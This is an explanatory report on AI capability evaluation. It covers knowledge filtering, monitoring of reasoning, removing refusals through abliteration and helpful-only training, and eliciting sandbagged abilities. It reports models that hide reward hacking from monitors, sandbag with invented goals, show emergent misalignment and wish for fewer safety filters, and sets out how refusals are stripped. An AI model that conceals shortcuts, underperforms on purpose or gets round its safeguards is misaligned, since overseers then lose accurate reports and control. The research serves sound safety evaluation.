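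The protection has limits even against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than extra steps, since the dataset and tests behind the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. The models they tested were also small and had far less training than competitive ones.

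Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering keeps working as models grow. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range in scale. For the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. This makes it less likely that the results in *Deep Ignorance* depend on its models being small.

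### What filtering did not prevent

A model can still use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made a filtered model much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

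Tests of a filtered model's full capability should therefore include a search engine, because an evaluator who tests the model without one will underestimate what the system people actually use can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give the model a search engine could also search without the model, so it may add little to what they could do alone. But this wouldn't hold if the hard part were understanding the papers rather than finding them.

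Filtering also seems to work poorly on propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such set of models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning either. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes it. Propensities don't depend on rare facts, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere in its training data.

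### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of misconduct. A typical example is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut, such as making the tests in a programming task pass without solving the problem. A developer may be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions reward hacking.

Google tested the effect of putting this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Anyone who monitored the model only through its reasoning would have reported a great improvement.

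But features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions during training, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, 11 silently and 89 with some mention. If the 26 per cent rise means that it took 126 at the end, about 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61 per cent refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared, so by this estimate the model mostly wrote less about its shortcuts rather than taking fewer. The 26 per cent is an indirect measure, but it would have to be badly wrong for shortcuts to have actually fallen by 61 per cent.

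In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because a model may discover more of them as training continues, even without the penalty.

OpenAI's experiments in 2025 had a partly different result. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of one type of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent. When OpenAI penalised another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, cheating declined but didn't stop, and the model no longer mentioned it. The penalty therefore removed the evidence that OpenAI would have needed to find the remaining cheating.

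### Why a penalty can teach concealment

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives that such penalties create. In a simple version, a model earns R if it completes a task by breaking a rule and r if it obeys. A monitor detects violations with probability d and then subtracts a penalty c. Breaking the rule pays if

R − d·c > r.

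Suppose a model gets a reward of R = 10 for breaking a rule and r = 6 for obeying it, with a penalty of c = 10 if the monitor catches a violation. Breaking the rule then earns more on average whenever d, the chance of being caught, is below 0.4. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule earns 5 on average, so training favours obedience. But a kind of violation that the monitor catches only one time in ten earns 9 on average, so training will reinforce it if the model ever tries it. Baum concludes that more training can make a model better at evading its monitor, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

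A penalty on written reasoning gives the model an especially strong incentive to hide a shortcut, because it can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut and still keep the full reward for taking it. A penalty on actions is harder to avoid, since the model has to give up the shortcut or disguise it in the finished work, where a careful check might still find it.

Baum's argument concerns what reward favours, but training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most. It reinforces only what a model tries, so a model may learn to obey before it finds a violation that the monitor misses. Penalties can work well when the monitor checks the finished work and d is high. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This decline could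 be a real change in behaviour. The evidence for that would be convincing if the testers identified cheating from what the models did, but much less so if they relied on what the models wrote.

### Evidence that would distinguish the two

To find out whether training changed a behaviour or only the evidence of it, an evaluator needs a detection method that was not used in the training. For shortcuts, this could be a set of hidden tests that only a genuine solution passes. The evaluator should report the total number of shortcuts alongside the share that the model mentions. If the total and the number mentioned both fall by 61 per cent, the penalty has probably worked. If only the number mentioned falls, the developer has lost a source of evidence without making the model safer. A second run without the penalty would show how much of either change the penalty caused.

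The best way to test whether knowledge has been removed is to compare the restricted model with one that never had it, as in the experiments with Korean. If the restricted model relearns the subject no faster than the other model under several kinds of retraining, and its other abilities are intact, removal is the most likely explanation. Developers seldom have such a model to compare with a large commercial one, because producing it means paying for another training run. Deeb and Roger's method doesn't need a comparison model, but it works only for facts that are independent of one another. They doubt it could work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

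Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. If a probe finds a secret in a model's activations, some trace of it remains. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with the unlearning method RMU even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. They also tried to defeat their own relearning test by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving others. The test detected the hidden knowledge, as retraining raised accuracy on those birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent. They warn that the test might still fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights.

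## Is a model without refusals still the same system?

To learn what refusals hide, evaluators test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They can switch off the filters around the model, retrain it to comply, or edit out the internal signal that accompanies refusal. Only retraining and editing change the weights, and they may change much more than the refusals.

### Ways to get past refusals

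Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

In Anthropic's tests of an earlier pair, Mythos 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, at skills such as writing programs that exploit security flaws. Fable 5, the form with filters, did about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would in effect have measured Opus 4.8. Filters can also lower scores on harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark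 of command-line tasks, by 5.1 points, although the tasks involved no cyberattacks.

Switching off the filters doesn't undo refusal training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models did. An evaluator who wants answers to those requests needs a helpful-only model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier helpful-only version to go back to. The developer then has to make one, for example by fine-tuning the model on compliant answers to harmful requests and rewarding compliance in reinforcement learning.

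Abliteration works on the model's activations instead. Researchers separately average the activations for requests the model refuses and for requests it answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space, and the researchers alter the model so that it can no longer represent anything along that direction. The method requires no harmful answers to train on, and anyone can apply it to an open-weight model.

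### What "no safeguards" means

Published results often don't make clear whether a model lacked its filters or its refusal training. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, although Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious requests. The card's summary more accurately describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards".

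Refusal training can determine whether a test produces a score. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign, and it scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and its targets were simulated. With refusal training intact, there might have been no score at all, since the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused the tasks in Anthropic's influence campaign test.

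OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is similarly ambiguous about a test of propensity. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI only switched off Sol's filters, the 48 per cent figure reflects a tendency of the model people were using. If OpenAI tested a helpful-only version, the training that removed the refusals may have caused some of the misconduct. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether Astra's safeguards were on.

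### Five models made to comply

Developers relied on helpful-only models for some time before anyone carefully studied the side effects of making them. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger did so in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), using three helpful-only Claude models and two altered Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Model | Refusals that remained | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | Few | Sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions; endorsed users' delusions |
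| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many | Often expressed regret after complying |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | Some | Sandbagged much more than ordinary Opus 4.5; endorsed delusions |
| Jinx 32B, a helpful-only Qwen3 | Few, mostly on Chinese politics | Suggested crimes to users; endorsed delusions; often expressed regret |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | Few | Some misconduct; endorsed delusions |

The refusals in Sonnet 4.5 mean evaluators can't take the label "helpful-only" on trust. They still need to count a helpful-only model's refusals, though these will usually leave much less uncertainty than an ordinary model's would.

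Sandbagging is harder to correct for. In one test, a model does simple arithmetic after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal in its instructions. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5, and in its written reasoning it put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The most likely explanation is that a model that has learned to follow every instruction also follows one that conflicts with doing the sums properly. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the set-up, so its better result doesn't prove that it would behave as well if it believed the situation was real. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

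Some of the models also behaved badly without being asked to, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the usual example, from OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on bad advice about one narrow topic makes a model malicious on unrelated ones. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, Jinx gave the worst answers to a standard set of eight questions. It recommended dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally cited imaginary instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 did much less of this, and mostly expressed a milder wish for fewer safety filters so that it could help users better. Khursheed and colleagues warn that such a preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

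OpenAI had seen the same side effect a year earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a misalignment score of 7 per cent for a helpful-only version of GPT-4o and attributes it to the helpful-only training. Further fine-tuning on certain datasets, some of them harmless, raised the score as much as threefold. Evaluators often fine-tune a helpful-only model again to draw out its best performance, which improves their estimate of its capability but may make its behaviour less representative.

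A model that has stopped refusing may still not give its best answer. Qwen models avoid questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, or answer them from the party's point of view. According to figures posted in the discussion of the study, ordinary Qwen3.5 refused 21 per cent of such questions and gave pro-party answers to 72.5 per cent. The abliterated version refused none and gave pro-party answers to 96.5 per cent. The edit apparently turned refusals into slanted answers. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have recorded it as a complete success.

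An evaluator may not be able to restore the original behaviour by telling a helpful-only model to refuse harmful requests. Most of the models kept complying when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. Their training had apparently broken the refusal mechanism instead of teaching them to follow any instruction.

### Whether compliance training was to blame

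Developers haven't published how they made these models, so Khursheed and colleagues couldn't explain why some behaved so much worse than others. To investigate, they trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed many of the same faults, and misalignment generally grew as training continued.

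Any fine-tuning might have done this, so the researchers ran a control in which they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that the compliance examples caused the misalignment. But the control covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

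The content of the examples seems to matter less than one might expect. A commenter on the study, who had spent a week on similar experiments, found that adding requests about torture and genocide to requests about weapons and drugs caused no further misalignment. Tone had a large effect, with plainly worded answers leading to much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. These experiments were informal, but Khursheed and colleagues also found that the source of the compliance examples made a difference. A developer might therefore get a better test model by choosing the examples more carefully.

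### A partial repair

Khursheed and colleagues got better results by training models to have a character as well as to comply. They wrote a "constitution" explaining what a helpful-only model should do and why, and trained their models on questions about it. In a further variant, they added synthetic documents based on the constitution.

Both variants reduced misalignment and expressions of regret, and made the models more likely to obey a system prompt that told them to refuse. To check whether the misalignment had merely become dormant, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents, but stayed far below the level in other helpful-only models.

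The repair was incomplete. The models still endorsed users' delusions, and their behaviour was worse when they answered without reasoning first. Helpful-only models also tended to ignore a user's distress, for example over a recent bereavement, and answer only the question. Models that had learned from the documents often described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants when asked about their training.

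For capability testing, the most serious remaining fault was sandbagging. The models trained on documents sandbagged significantly more than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues had trained. They occasionally sandbagged even without an assigned goal, and in their reasoning they gave an invented goal, such as avoiding unlearning. Training on documents therefore gave models the most coherent character but also made their test scores less trustworthy, at least when they had read that a high score would lead to retraining.

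### Models that refuse before safety training

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, can also refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator cannot assume that a base model is a version without refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models made from them. The base models refused 48 per cent on average and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm and not just failing to follow instructions.

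One explanation is contamination of the training data. Text from the internet now includes many refusals by chatbots, and some developers filter their data or add synthetic conversations. But LLaMA 1, whose training data came almost entirely from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia, an open model trained on a public dataset, refused 13 per cent, according to the discussion of the post. Contamination may well account for the fluent refusals of newer models, but it can't explain all refusals. A system that predicts how an assistant would reply may have learned that assistants turn down such requests.

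The exact refusal rates mean little, because small changes in the prompt alter them and the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". The kind of refusal matters more to evaluators. Under some conditions, LLaMA 1 gave what the researchers call incompetent refusals, which are replies to the effect that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. An evaluator could easily score such a reply as a failed attempt in a capability test.

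Starting from a base model doesn't avoid side effects either. When Khursheed and colleagues trained some base models to follow instructions on mathematics data alone, the models often refused harmful requests. Compliance training then tended to produce more emergent misalignment in these models than in models that had already had safety training.

### One mechanism or several

If a single internal signal caused every refusal, removing it might leave everything else intact. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations had a strong influence on refusal, and abliteration was developed from that finding. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied a wider range of refusals in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026). Their eleven sets of requests covered crimes, hate speech, questions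 too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities, among other things.

They computed a refusal direction for each set and measured the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. When the researchers amplified any one of them, though, the models refused nearly everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording.

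Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Removing only the direction for ordinary safety refusals suppressed refusals of that kind but left many others. On a mixed set of harmful prompts that the models had refused, this got past 2 to 14 per cent of the refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all eleven sets got past 70 to 87 per cent. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core with more specialised features around it. An evaluator who removes only the safety direction may still get responses stating that the model is incapable of a task.

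Refusals are difficult to remove cleanly because refusals of harmful requests overlap, inside the model, with refusals to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds using 213 matched groups of questions, in which each unanswerable or harmful question had a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. In all six models they tested, the two refusal directions were closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The directions diverged mainly in later layers, where one became associated with uncertainty and the other with policy.

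An edit that removes the common part could therefore also make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. Guessing instead might raise its score on a multiple-choice test and lower it on a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Another commenter on the helpful-only study reported an effect of this kind in an abliterated model, which repeated popular falsehoods more readily even though a probe of its activations indicated that it still represented the true answers. An evaluator who scored only the answers would have concluded that the model knew less than before.

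### Which version answers which question

A helpful-only model is the best available guide to many dangerous capabilities. If it completes a task that the original refuses, the original probably had the ability too, unless the compliance examples taught it. Removing refusals can also damage a model, and a damaged model's poor results are weak evidence of what the original can do. Evaluators can check for damage by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI's compliance-trained gpt-oss passed such a check, but the fine-tuned models in the FAR.AI study typically did not.

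A helpful-only model is a poor guide to the original model's propensities, because its developer has retrained the tendencies that the evaluator wants to measure. If Jinx recommends a crime, that doesn't show that the original Qwen3 would. Nor does good behaviour in a helpful-only model show that the original would behave well, since the original may have kept tendencies that the retraining removed. To measure propensity, evaluators should use the original weights and turn off any filters that would cut a test short.

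| Version tested | What has changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Nothing | What users will encounter, and how well the safeguards work |
| Filters off | Only the software around the model | How the model tends to behave, and its ability at tasks it doesn't refuse |
| Helpful-only | The weights, through retraining | Ability at tasks the original refuses |
| Abliterated | The weights, through editing | The same, if the edit has not damaged the model |
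| Base model | It lacks all later training | Little about either the abilities or the conduct of the finished model |

Models whose weights might be stolen or openly released are an exception. An attacker who obtains the weights will probably remove the model's refusals, so the helpful-only version resembles the system the attacker would run. Any new tendency to cause harm that results from removing the refusals is then part of the danger.

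### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Since evaluators can't answer every question by testing one version, Bowen and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that companies report evaluation results from both before and after adding safeguards. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to release even if it seldom refuses, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a company's own service, but nobody should publish its weights.

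Few companies then reported results both with and without safeguards. Among the reports surveyed by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave the most detailed comparison. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often it refused. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Meta described some tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public versions.

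Bowen and colleagues had no such access either, so for their case study they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the public models would answer. They then rewrote some as open questions, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model answered rather than refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. GPT-4o answered half of the unsafe questions, and the other three models answered 10 to 15 per cent of these.

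If the limit on chemistry knowledge were 60 per cent, o1 and GPT-4o would both be too capable to release without safeguards, but only GPT-4o would lack effective ones. If the limit were 80 per cent, all four models would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about its successors. The case study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models, because the limits were hypothetical and, with only 39 questions, a compliance rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 points.

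Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should also help a company prepare for stronger models and for the failure of its safeguards. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, either that the model can't do harm or that it reliably refuses to. The reply seems right for misuse, the subject of their proposal. But comparing the versions with and without safeguards assumes that they differ only in those safeguards, and the helpful-only study shows that they can differ in other ways. Companies should therefore also report results for the original weights with the filters off.

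Recent system cards go further than those of early 2025. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports both the fully trained model's refusals on influence campaigns and the results of the helpful-only version, which fell well short of being able to run an operation on its own. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic says it will state which version of the model it tested in each evaluation, and it gives some outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic has also checked its capability tests for refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its account of having another Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained ones.

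OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that refusals can make scores underestimate a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, and suspects that a few large improvements in Astra's biology scores come from how OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If so, some of Astra's apparent progress over the older model came from a change in scoring. A company that changes how it treats refusals can avoid this confusion by rescoring the older model under the new rule.

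## Which elicitation methods recover a hidden ability?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee that it will do its best, since some helpful-only models still sandbag. Evaluators need other elicitation methods, and a way to tell whether those methods work. They can't find out by testing an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it could do at its best. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden ability they have already measured, then try to recover it without using their knowledge of how it was hidden.

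### Models with a known hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard model for such experiments, the password-locked model, which performs badly unless its prompt contains a password. The researchers fine-tuned a capable model on good answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. In programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer like a model with 1 billion when the password was missing. The researchers can measure the model's full ability by using the password, so they know exactly how much ability an elicitation method could recover.

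They can then score each method by the share of the gap that it closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked, 50 per cent with the password and 46 per cent after elicitation, the method has regained 36 of the 40 percentage points hidden by the lock, a recovery of 90 per cent. A recovery above 100 per cent means the method did more than undo the lock, perhaps by teaching the model something.

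A password-locked model follows a simple learned rule, while a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might react to attempts to elicit its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their training made the good behaviour prominent, which may make it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden ability. A method that fails on password-locked models therefore deserves little trust, but one that succeeds still needs further testing.

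*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and an Anthropic researcher. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, and then 80 more in which it could train them.

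### Prompting and worked examples

Prompting changes only the input, so anyone who can use a model can try it. Greenblatt and colleagues gave their locked models worked examples, guesses at the password and simple jailbreaks. Only prompts containing something very close to the real password improved the answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), by Le, Tan and Williams-King, reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning worked on programming, and steering failed on both.

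Even on multiple-choice questions, the same prompt can raise one model's score and lower another's. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, instructed several models to underperform and then added five worked examples to the prompt. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 27 to 73 per cent, which was higher than after fine-tuning. Mistral-24B's fell from 24 to 16 per cent. Guessing among four options would have scored 25 per cent, and a score well below that is evidence of hidden knowledge. Mistral probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, unless it often failed to give a valid answer.

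Cedar gave no such clue, because its scores looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. Cedar improved less than two honest models did. Honest models also differed in which prompts helped them, so the blue team couldn't establish how much improvement was normal. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points, and the team correctly suspected it, but the same kind of evidence also led them to suspect honest models.

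### Correct demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers has the widest support. On programming and mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by training on a single demonstration, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

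The method did not fully recover the models' ability to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Their explanations improved quickly but were never as good as those they gave with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning had originally made the models better at this task than imitating the reference explanations could.

In the auditing game, the blue team repeatedly trained models on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a task from the test. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password on every test where they tried this. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Most of the 35-point gain would therefore have come from something other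 than undoing the sandbagging.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations may not recover a model's full ability if the demonstrations are weak. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their own full ability. The team applies this result to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which included fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding an ability beyond its predecessor's, that training might not have revealed all of it. The same problem would arise with human demonstrators if a model became better than they are.

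### Training on a different task

Evaluators who want to avoid writing demonstrations of dangerous work could instead train the model on harmless tasks, to try to stop it from sandbagging on the dangerous ones too. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this can work. They locked a model on several subjects, trained it on 512 demonstrations from just one, and usually recovered as much ability on the others as when they trained on all of them. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were already weaker before the training. Training on subjects outside the locked set was not very effective.

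The auditing game produced similar results. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and one demonstration from the science test raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on general reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. This is probably because training on a task removes sandbagging elsewhere only if the model was also sandbagging on that task.

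An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a model is more like Cedar or Oak. If training on harmless tasks raises the model's score on a dangerous test, that is evidence of a hidden ability. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still be hiding the ability the test measures, and only demonstrations from that test would address this possibility.

### When fine-tuning did worse than prompting

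Niyigaba and colleagues report much poorer results from fine-tuning the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. These models are versions of Mistral 7B. All have a password lock, and some also have circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations when the password is missing. The table gives accuracy after each method.

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
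|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the reply for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On both models that had only a password lock, plain prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin, so fine-tuning does not always rank first. But Le and colleagues, using eleven password-locked models they had built, found that fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 per cent of the gap on multiple-choice questions.

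The number of demonstrations may account for much of this disagreement. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice tests, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues used between four and sixteen in another comparison. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the locked base model. An evaluator who fine-tuned once, on a handful of questions, could easily have concluded that nothing was hidden. Trying several methods and keeping the best score is a simple way to guard against this mistake, provided that the final test uses fresh questions.

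### Scores instead of answers

When nobody can write a correct answer but a person or a program can recognise one, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. In one version that Greenblatt and colleagues tested, the locked model attempts 640 problems and the researchers train it on the 64 best attempts. They repeat this cycle 50 times.

This method recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining errors in code, but only if the locked model already succeeded often enough. If the model solves one problem in ten, a round of 640 attempts yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training batch. If it solves one in a thousand, about half of all rounds contain no correct answer, and the model then trains on its own mistakes. In the experiments, the method did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that could hardly do mathematics,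 and it failed completely when the locked model produced random text. A model might also resist by deliberately never succeeding, which the next section discusses.

A few demonstrations, even mediocre ones, can help recover a hidden ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with supervisors less capable than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, fine-tuning on the supervisor's demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 per cent of full performance, even when the supervisor was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Neither step was reliable alone. Fine-tuning seems to break the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so that it produces some correct ones for reinforcement learning to reward.

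This is encouraging for evaluators who are less skilled than the model they are testing. They don't need to give it examples as good as its best work, as long as they can get it to make real attempts and can tell better answers from worse ones.

### Anti-refusal training and noise

Anti-refusal training uncovered dangerous abilities that refusals had hidden in gpt-oss. The blue team trained Cedar and Oak, whose abilities were not hidden by refusals, to comply with harmful requests. Refusals soon fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell too. Other training settings tried after the game didn't help.

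Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had reported success with compliance training on password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies used training examples much closer to the test questions. If so, the examples probably helped mostly by resembling demonstrations of the task, rather than by removing refusals. Developers therefore shouldn't treat compliance training as a substitute for elicitation on the test itself.

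Another method adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging before the ability. It works fairly well on models that sandbag because a prompt tells them to. In Niyigaba and colleagues' study, noise roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the test of academic knowledge, from 27 to 56 per cent. But when Le and colleagues tried it on their eleven password-locked models, it never recovered more than 3 per cent of the gap. On Cedar and Oak, the best noise level raised scores by about 9 per cent of their starting value on tasks where the models sandbagged, and by about 4 per cent where they didn't. An evaluator could hardly tell whether gains this small came from hidden ability or chance.

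### Why elicitation was easier than detection

The blue team lost the auditing game, even though one demonstration could restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model. To win, the team had to assign at least 90 per cent to the sandbagging models and at most 50 per cent to the honest ones.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
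|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

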